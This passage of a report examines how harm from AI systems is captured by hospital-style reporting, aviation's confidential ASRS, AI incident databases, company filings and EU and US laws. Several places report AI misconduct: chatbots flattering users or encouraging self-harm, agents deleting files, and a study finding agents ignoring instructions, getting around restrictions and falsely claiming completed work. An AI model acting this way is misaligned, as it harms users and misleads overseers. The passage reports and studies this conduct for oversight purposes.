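These categories suit a broken pump better than a program that works as designed but gives poor advice to some patients. An algorithm may do worse on a population unlike the one in its training data, or become less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Babic and colleagues point out that neither problem fits the usual idea of a malfunction. A single report is also unlikely to reveal either problem, because a doctor sees only one wrong result. Someone has to compare many results to find, for example, that most of the errors involve older women.

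*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the standard naming system for devices has no codes for AI, so researchers had to screen reports by hand. Software updates also complicate investigations. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 45% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received a new software version. Unless a report gives the version, an investigator may test software that has already changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers similarly could not connect users' complaints with the servers that had produced the bad answers.

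A more useful form would have fields for the software and version the hospital was using, the software's recommendation, and whether anyone accepted or changed it. The hospital could fill in the software and version automatically, because a nurse at the end of a shift is unlikely to know a version number. ECRI has expanded its own reporting network to collect errors and near misses involving AI, which should produce more examples, but calculating how often these events occur would also require hospitals to record how often staff use the tool.

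### What carries over to AI products

Reporting can be useful even when it captures a small share of harm. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse in Pennsylvania who noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She tested her colleagues' pagers and none worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but the other units had not noticed. Engineers fixed it within about two and a half hours of her report.

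AI products are well suited to this kind of discovery, because one fault can affect many people. Suppose a fault harms several people and each case has a 14% chance of a report, independent of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.86ⁿ

where n is the number of people harmed. With ten people the chance is 78%, and with 20 it is 95%. But the cases of fluid overload show where this reasoning fails. If nobody thinks of an event as harm, the chance of a report is close to zero for each person, and it stays low however many people the fault affects. Flattery by a chatbot is probably closer to fluid overload than to a dead pager.

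Hospitals had trained staff on the spot, but in the first study they heard about only 2 of the 18 worst events. Eighteen is a small number, but the second study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. This should also worry anyone who runs an AI product, because a company that accepts missing minor complaints may be wrong to assume that it will hear about the worst cases.

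Hospital capture rates don't transfer to AI complaints. Nurses filed most of the hospital reports, and a person talking to a chatbot at night has no staff member there to file one. But pressing a button in an app is much easier than completing a hospital form. A company that received 140 complaints and divided by 14% to estimate 1,000 harms would have no basis for that estimate.

The method transfers only to products where a record kept for another purpose shows what happened to the person. A benefits agency has case files, so Michigan could have taken a random sample of its automated fraud findings and had staff decide each one again. A hospital that uses AI to write notes can compare a sample of them with recordings of the appointments, if it keeps the recordings.

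A chatbot's log reveals much less about harm than a medical record does. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for signs of harm, much as the nurses searched medical records for triggers, but a medical record also contains test results, other people's observations and, if the patient returns to the same hospital, what happened next.

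## How confidential reporting works in aviation, and where it fails

Hospital staff mostly report harm to their own employer, but pilots in the United States can report to NASA, which doesn't employ them and can't punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since 1976, and people who want a similar system for AI often use it as a model. It is good at getting professionals to admit mistakes, but it cannot make anybody act on their reports, and a collision in 2025 showed how serious that limitation is.

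### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, bad weather forced TWA Flight 514 to divert from Washington National Airport to Dulles. A controller at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and directs its air traffic, cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach 44 nautical miles out and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to go straight down to 1,800 feet. His chart showed 1,800 feet in one drawing, but another gave 3,400 feet for a stretch farther from the airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, he noticed the 3,400 on the way down, discussed it with his crew and decided it didn't apply. The plane hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

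Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night on the same approach, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for confidential reporting. They landed safely and only then realised how low they had been. They reported the mistake through an internal programme that their airline had started that January with a promise not to punish anyone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, described the airline's response in its crash report, which FAA (2022) reproduces. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future clear planes for this approach from about 30 miles out and usually watch them on radar. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, so it made no recommendation to the FAA. The airline warned its own crews that the words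 "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but TWA's pilots never got that notice.

Better sharing between airlines might have saved Flight 514, but the US Air Force and TWA itself had already warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. The NTSB found that the FAA contributed to the crash by failing to clear up confusion it had known about for years. Witnesses also told investigators that people kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The reporting system that followed dealt with the fear and the lack of sharing, but gave nobody a new duty to act on warnings.

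The FAA first tried to collect reports itself in 1975, but after six months it had none, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), told AOPA that the pilots' union had insisted that the FAA not receive the reports. NASA took over and opened the new system on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports, sent out 130 alerts and got responses to 108 of them, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The change of recipient probably explains much of the difference, but officials had also pushed for stronger immunity, and representatives of the aviation community promoted the system to their unions.

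### What the FAA promises a reporter

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists four principles behind the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS): voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. Nobody has to file a report, NASA removes the names, the FAA waives certain penalties, and the people who read the reports have no part in enforcement. To protect that independence, NASA bars ASRS analysts and managers from holding a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

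The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish the people involved. A reporter also gets some protection if the FAA finds out about the mistake in another way. Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA can open a case using the radar evidence. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), however, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

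1. The pilot broke the rule by accident, not on purpose.
2. The event was not a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.

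The FAA can still record a violation even when it waives the penalty. That finding would count under the third condition, so the pilot may be unable to use the waiver again for five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Controllers who belong to a separate FAA reporting programme are covered by that programme's terms instead.

These limits make the bargain easier to defend, because a pilot who reports a near miss keeps their licence, but nobody can escape responsibility for a crash by filing a report.

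Immunity could be a common reason to file a report. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file for this reason, because about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, but the other 58% or so might.

### One report, from the form to the alert

In 2023 ASRS sent an alert about a holding pattern, the loop a plane flies while it waits, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the loop, so a pilot could turn one way while the controller expected the other. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle a report like this.

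The reporter fills in a form online or on paper, putting their name and contact details on a part called the identification strip. Within five working days, two analysts read the report and decide how urgent it is, and one of them may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. Many of the analysts are active or retired pilots. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved, combine reports about the same event, and eventually destroy the originals. An airport may appear in the public database as "ZZZ". The drawback is that nobody can phone the reporter a year later, when a similar case raises a new question.

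If the analysts see a hazard, they send the anonymous details to an organisation that can fix it. They send urgent cases as Alert Bulletins and others as For Your Information notices, and staff discuss some cases with the FAA in a monthly call. ASRS can't order anyone to act. For Gipper, an FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed and said it should have them corrected by 5 October.

Some ASRS alerts prompt action outside aviation. Connell describes pilots who reported blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert. ASRS issued an alert, the state's energy commission heard about it, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors. A single airline's internal programme would have had trouble getting that change made.

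Most reports don't lead to an alert or even a detailed record. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% enter the ASRS database, and AOPA says about 7% appear online. For the rest, ASRS keeps only a broad category.

### Who reports, and what the totals mean

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA gives this breakdown for February 2026:

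| Reporter | Reports |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
| General aviation pilots (mostly private flying) | 1,418 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
| Military and other | 672 |
| Controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |
| Total | 8,846 |

Anyone may file a report, but passengers aren't listed as a separate category. Even if every report under "Military and other" came from a passenger, passengers would account for less than 8% of the total. This makes sense for flying, since a passenger can't tell that the plane is at the wrong altitude. It also means that ASRS gets most of its reports from the people who operate the system and few from passengers, who are most of the people an accident could kill.

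The totals can't be used as accident rates. Monthly reports to ASRS rose about 22-fold, from about 400 in its early days to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. Reporting is easier now, and airlines can forward reports from their own programmes. Annual intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each remaining flight was safer. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample.

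Radar can provide an independent count of events in aviation, as medical records did in the hospital studies. Investigators had reason to use it after the worst US air accident since 2001.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew south along the Potomac River in Washington on Route 4, an FAA helicopter route that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. A helicopter at the route's recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane landing on that runway. A controller had asked an American Airlines jet to switch to runway 33. The helicopter crew twice said they could see the jet and asked to avoid it themselves, a practice called visual separation. The two aircraft collided, killing all 67 people on board.

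The NTSB published 74 findings and 50 recommendations a year later in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The details come from NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (DCA is the airport's code).

Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport through their companies' programmes, or about 1.5 a month. Radar showed helicopters on two of the charted routes coming within 500 feet of planes 5.6 times a month. Counting every encounter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically gives 390 a month, or more than 15,000 from October 2021 to December 2024. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reported that the aircraft were within 200 feet vertically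 and 1,500 feet sideways in 85 of those encounters, which matches the number of pilot reports only by coincidence.

The report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of events that occurred, is 27% with the 500-foot limit and 0.4% with the looser one. Neither figure is a proper capture rate, because the periods differ, pilots also used other reporting systems, and two aircraft half a mile apart may be safe if one pilot can see the other. But the ratio depends heavily on how a close call is defined, and the FAA had no standard definition.

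### Who knew what

| Who | What they had before the collision | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar data, automatic risk flags, controllers' reports and some pilots' reports | An analysis that identified the collision risk |
| Controllers in the tower | Daily experience of the route | Authority to change it |
| PSA Airlines, which flew the jet | Its pilots' reports and data from collision-avoidance equipment | Access to radar data on close encounters |
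| US Army | Almost no information about close encounters | Flight-data monitoring and reports from pilots |
| NASA | At least one report, from 2015, of a near miss with a plane circling to runway 33 | Power to order a change |

The FAA had by far the most information. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule rather than how likely a collision had been. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so two aircraft could pass very close and still comply. The reviewers classified none of the 874 events as a near midair collision. Pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period, but the reviewers did not normally look up voluntary reports.

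Controllers filed 520 reports about the airport through the FAA's confidential programme for controllers between January 2011 and August 2023. After a near miss in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, some of them formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 or removing the part beside the airport. Senior managers didn't adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots. The agency refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

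In 2023 the regional control centre asked for a lower rate of arrivals at the airport. Its manager told investigators that the request was not passed further up because it was "too political". Controllers kept fitting the traffic in, and their use of visual separation had gradually departed from the written rules.

Fear played some part in this. Controllers in the tower said they felt comfortable filing confidential reports, but other FAA staff feared retaliation, and one specialist would talk to investigators only after her retirement was final. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, Homendy told senators that retaliation happened even after the organisations at the NTSB's hearing had promised to prevent it.

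The NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army helicopter unit, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. The pilots didn't explain why. Protection from punishment addresses only fear of consequences, which is one of the reasons pilots gave for not reporting in research the NTSB cites. They also cited the effort of filing and a belief that nothing would change.

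Some helicopter operators never learned that they had been involved in a close call. Airliners carry equipment that tells the crew to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close, but a helicopter without the same equipment may receive no warning. The FAA had no routine way to tell operators that their helicopters had triggered these instructions. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

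The working group picked out the right stretch of river years before the accident and proposed a specific remedy. The danger was still less obvious then than it looks in hindsight. Most of the 390 monthly encounters may have been harmless, and the NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of the collision warnings controllers receive are nuisance alerts.

In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, keep a public database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved. In February 2026, Homendy said the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still lacked a simple definition of a close encounter. The Department of Transportation replied that the FAA had acted immediately on the urgent recommendations and would diligently consider the rest.

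### An equivalent for AI

Proposals to apply this model to AI borrow different parts of it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that competition discourages disclosure, because a company that reveals its failures hurts its own reputation and can't trust its rivals to do the same. It suggests letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party until the law requires disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes collecting reports from both developers and the people and firms that use their models, and cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting.

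*Beyond Training* (2026) describes the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that incident reporting under the European Union's AI Act would work better if it were separate from liability and if independent authorities investigated the incidents. The paper adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

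As in aviation, the obvious people to report problems are professionals, because they know what should have happened. An engineer might discover that a safety classifier had been off all weekend, or a doctor might catch a dangerous error in an AI-written note just before signing it. But some systems act without a professional reviewing their output. Michigan's MiDAS sent out fraud findings that no employee had checked, so the person accused was often the first to notice a mistake. A confidential channel for staff would have received few reports of those cases.

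The penalty that someone reporting an AI problem would escape is less clear. The FAA can offer pilots valuable protection because it controls their licences. Software engineers don't need a licence. They are more likely to fear losing their job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator can't simply waive either. Legislators would have to ban retaliation and make such agreements unenforceable against anyone who reports to the official recipient.

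A company might want protection from fines, and a regulator could offer it on terms like the FAA's, for unintentional mistakes that the company reports promptly. The five-year condition would fit poorly, because a pilot may go a whole career without a violation, while a company with hundreds of millions of users could use up its waiver in a week. But without a limit of some kind, the company could report every failure and never pay a fine. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict the waiver to near misses and require the company to fix the fault. Families like the Raines would then still be free to sue over harm that has already happened.

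Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ" helps because many crews fly similar routes. A report about an unreleased model might narrow the source to a team of ten people, even with all names removed. The recipient could leave out technical details or wait for several similar reports before publishing, but then other companies would learn less or learn later.

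An organisation doing for AI what NASA does for aviation reporting would need technical knowledge, secure funding and no role in enforcement. In the United States, the standards agency NIST is probably the closest match, because it studies AI and does not regulate AI companies. NIST would need a legal guarantee like the one that stops the FAA from using ASRS reports against pilots. An industry body might understand the technology better, but NASA's objections to relying on airlines' internal programmes would also apply to it: fear of liability can distort an investigation, and companies may be tempted to hide unflattering information.

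A nonprofit would have more independence from the companies but could not waive a government fine. The Partnership on AI, for example, was experimenting in 2021 with a database that took reports from developers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that, as of May 2024, this database and a similar one accepted reports from anyone but offered no incentive to file. Staffing need not be a great obstacle, since ASRS took in about 94,000 reports in 2017 with a staff of 28, some part-time, according to AOPA.

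The events in Washington suggest adding a duty to reply, which ASRS lacks. If the recipient sent an AI company an alert, the company could have 30 days to publish what it would do, or its reasons for doing nothing. The regulator should face the same deadline, since in Washington the regulator left the controllers without an answer.

Companies would also need to agree on what counts as a near miss. An AI agent that starts deleting customer records before an employee stops it is a clear case, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that encourages a delusion for three messages and then recommends a doctor should count. With a definition, a company could search its logs for similar events, much as the NTSB used radar, and tell the other firms whose products were involved.

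None of this helps when the professionals don't recognise a harm, as hospital staff often didn't. An engineer who finds a classifier switched off knows that something is wrong, but one who sees satisfaction scores rise after an update that flatters users may think the update worked.

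## AI incident databases and the duty to report

A public database can record harm from an AI system even if the company responsible never mentions it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, expect such databases to remain the main record of AI harm for the foreseeable future. But most entries come from news reports, so a harm usually goes unrecorded unless a journalist covers it.

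### How the databases find and check incidents

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, so nobody has to prove that the AI was at fault. Anyone can submit a report. Human editors then decide whether it describes a distinct incident, and they group reports of the same event under one title.

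A group of 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each. Most send in articles they come across, though some set up keyword alerts or search for cases. The database also accepts court filings, academic papers and social media posts.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Software takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the OECD's definition of an incident covers harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations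 of legal rights.

Automation makes the monitor's count less reliable. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count an incident twice if a newspaper picks up the story a week late. It also takes in articles about general trends rather than particular events.

The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), relies on people to select entries, as the AI Incident Database does. In one entry, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

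In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases in September 2026 and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. AIAAIC therefore probably has more than 1,000 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks.

Few entries seem to come directly from affected people. The OECD monitor draws on news alone. Someone harmed by an AI system can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and some of its 934 anonymous submissions may have come from such people, but there is no way to tell how many. More often, affected people are quoted in an article or are plaintiffs in a lawsuit.

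The databases also lack most of what the company knows. Ezell and colleagues point out that entries rarely include sensitive material, such as an AI agent's reasoning or browsing history, because nobody has to supply it. A reader can learn that an agent deleted a customer's files but usually not why. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

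### How an incident drops out

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database:

1. **Detection:** someone can see that harm has happened.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises that an AI system played a part.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and it survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
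6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition.

In the invented case described earlier, a woman sent her brother a chatbot's message cutting off contact. The brother knows he has been hurt, but he thinks his sister wrote the message, so the incident fails at attribution. His sister knows a chatbot wrote it, but she is unlikely to call a newspaper about a family quarrel, so the incident also fails at disclosure. If she posted about it online, one of the database's contributors would still have to notice the post.

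If each of the six filters let through half the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would reach the database. Some harms are also more likely to get through than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer. They expect the databases to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, if no applicant has the resources to pursue a case and no journalist reports it.

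Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to measure how many incidents the AI Incident Database misses, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency's data contain 526 incidents for 2024 and 975 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for self-driving incidents that caused injury or damage and found four entries for each year, less than 1% of the official count.

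That comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat. One entry can cover many crashes, and the four entries for 2024 describe between 15 and 305 harms. Many of the official reports also concern only property damage, which the press has little reason to cover. But the official count rose 85% in a year while the number of database entries stayed the same, so anyone relying on the entries would have missed the increase.

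### Separating more harm from more use

A rising incident count, like a rise in the complaints a company receives, can reflect more danger, more use or more reporting. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate danger from use. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using official figures if they exist and related data or expert opinion if they don't. If the plausible range for either estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no answer.

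The next step is to compare the two trends. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure is rising. This gives four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring closely |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
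| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue what seems to be working |

Total harm can grow even when a trajectory is labeled "mitigating." Mengesha and colleagues give self-driving cars this label. They estimate that the cars drove 78 million miles in the United States in 2024 and 156 million in 2025, so reported incidents fell from about 6.7 to 6.3 per million miles even though their total number nearly doubled.

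Even that small fall is uncertain. The plausible range for mileage was 75 to 86 million miles in 2024 and 145 to 171 million in 2025. With the highest figure for 2024 and the lowest for 2025, the rate rises from 6.1 to 6.7, and the trajectory becomes "escalating". The errors in the two years probably run in the same direction, which makes a fall more likely. But even for this kind of AI harm, which is among the best documented, the direction of the trend depends on an estimate of mileage.

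### The self-harm case

The April 2026 version of the paper also applies the method to the harder question of how many people in the United States who use chatbots for emotional support each year receive replies that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 17 for 2025. Because two was too few to analyze, Mengesha and colleagues used the OECD monitor instead, which had eight for 2024 and 55 for 2025. They estimated that the number of people using chatbots for emotional support rose from 64 million (plausible range 54 to 73 million) to 88 million (75 to 99 million). Harm appeared to have grown much faster than use, so they classified the trajectory as escalating. They had medium confidence in the trend in use and low-to-medium confidence in the trend in harm.

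The harm estimates for those entries are very hard to believe. The eight entries for 2024 describe between 9 and 17 harms, while the 55 for 2025 describe between 100,000 and a million, most likely because the later entries include coverage of a company statistic. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure is worldwide and counts everyone who showed those signs, whether or not ChatGPT's reply was harmful.

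Counting entries instead of harms gives a more plausible increase:

growth in entries per user = (55 ÷ 8) ÷ (88 ÷ 64) = 5

But a fivefold rise in the share of incidents that get recorded would produce the same result, even if the danger to each user stayed the same. That share probably rose somewhat, because the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025 gave reporters a reason to look for similar cases. Mengesha and colleagues themselves suspect that the low numbers for 2024 reflect limited awareness.

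The exposure estimate is also indirect. The researchers had no survey of emotional support use, so they used Pew Research Center figures on people who use ChatGPT for entertainment or to learn new things, and assumed that ChatGPT had 80% of the market. Emotional use may have grown faster than either of those uses. If it had tripled while harm grew 1.7-fold, harm per user would have fallen to 57% of its earlier level, and the trajectory would have been "mitigating".

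The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that public reports of such harm rose sharply in 2025. That increase is a good reason to ask chatbot companies for the number of users who seek emotional support and a graded sample of the replies those users receive.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents that harmed children or could plausibly have done so. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Two researchers classified the harm in each incident and chose the one failure most directly involved.

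Of the incidents, 779 were attributed mainly to the way people had deployed, designed or governed a product, and only 196 to a technical failure of the model. The largest category of harm, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how AI systems depicted them. In Almendralejo, Spain, for instance, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so its ratings and user complaints would not have represented them.

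The split between deployment and technical failures is tentative because the two researchers' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. The reports on 112 incidents didn't contain enough detail to classify the harm to the individual child.

The larger gap is that none of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Each one came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and that affects which harms appear at all. Jiao and colleagues expect the databases to undercount dependence on a chatbot, because it grows slowly and in private and seldom produces an event anyone would report. A child who spends every evening with an AI companion may not see this as harm, and the parents may not know about it.

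Jiao and colleagues didn't record which channel first revealed each incident, so they can't tell whether schools, courts or reporters find the most. They propose mandatory disclosure with a few extra fields, including the child's age band and whether the child had used the system. Those fields would allow a separate count of children like the girls in Almendralejo, though an adult would still fill in the form.

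### Incidents and company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with the incidents in the databases. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had warned about the relevant type before the incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

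For half of those incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned about the first type of harm but didn't mention the second before or after it happened.

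The share of incidents for which companies failed to disclose the relevant risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test for disclosure is lenient, because a general warning that AI may produce errors counts for every later error of that type. In nearly nine in ten of the 845 incidents where the company disclosed the risk both before and after, the wording either stayed the same or changed only in an unspecific way. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases.

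The low figure of 33 shows that filings are a poor way to learn about harm to anyone other than shareholders. It doesn't mean that companies broke the law, since one incident may be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Filings also leave out companies that aren't registered with the Commission. OpenAI, which was outside the sample, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Because the study starts from the databases, it can't detect harms that both journalists and companies missed.

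### Searching public posts

Another way to avoid depending on journalists is to look for evidence that users publish themselves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X, formerly Twitter, for signs of "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They included related behaviour that might be a precursor, such as ignoring instructions, getting around restrictions or misleading a user about completed work. The search ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four steps:

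1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or an alarmed reaction, and had an image or a link to a shared conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. A stronger model read each remaining post and any screenshots, then scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
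4. The researchers merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts were therefore ones that might have been relevant, and the stronger model rejected more than 99% of them. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. At that score, a transcript or screenshot looks more like scheming than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, though some users permanently lost data.

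Two people graded 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. The model agreed with their combined judgement slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scores, but the check did not cover relevant posts that the keywords missed. The search would not normally have found a post that described an incident only in words, with no screenshot or link.

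The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these incidents. An agent that wipes one programmer's files rarely makes the news. Posts can also appear within minutes, while a news-based entry may take weeks or months.

X still gives a distorted sample. Its users include many technology professionals, so programming tools appear often and software for schools or benefit offices rarely does. Employees may be unable to share a transcript without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Screenshots can be faked, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions. Users also can't post about deception they never discover, such as an agent's convincing but false claim that it ran a test.

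Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject is unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, several new AI agents came out during those months, and the researchers had no count of their users. Without that count, the rise can't be classified as escalating or mitigating.

### What European law requires

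A legal duty to report could reveal harm that no journalist or user has publicised. The European Union's AI Act creates such a duty for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. In effect, the law demands something like an oversight dashboard. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority that supervises the market in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to any of these results:

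- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident. The reports go to authorities, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them.

According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

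Judging by the structure of the Act, Articles 72 and 73 still appear to apply from 2 August 2026, the general date listed in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so providers will probably have little to report under either article until December 2027.

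A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system in this sense, but since August 2025 Article 55 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Article 85 is the part of the Act that affected people can use themselves. It lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the market authority, whether or not they used the system. It also applies from August 2026, and it covers more than high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent takes effect on 2 December 2026. From that date, a girl in the position of those in Almendralejo can complain about such an app even if she has never used it.

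A complaint under Article 85 has to concern a breach of the Act, and the case of the chatbot that came between the woman and her brother probably didn't involve one. The authority must take complaints into account when it supervises the market, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a remedy or require a public record of the complaint.

### California and New York

The American laws cover far fewer incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful "frontier" models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to make similar reports within 72 hours from January 2027.

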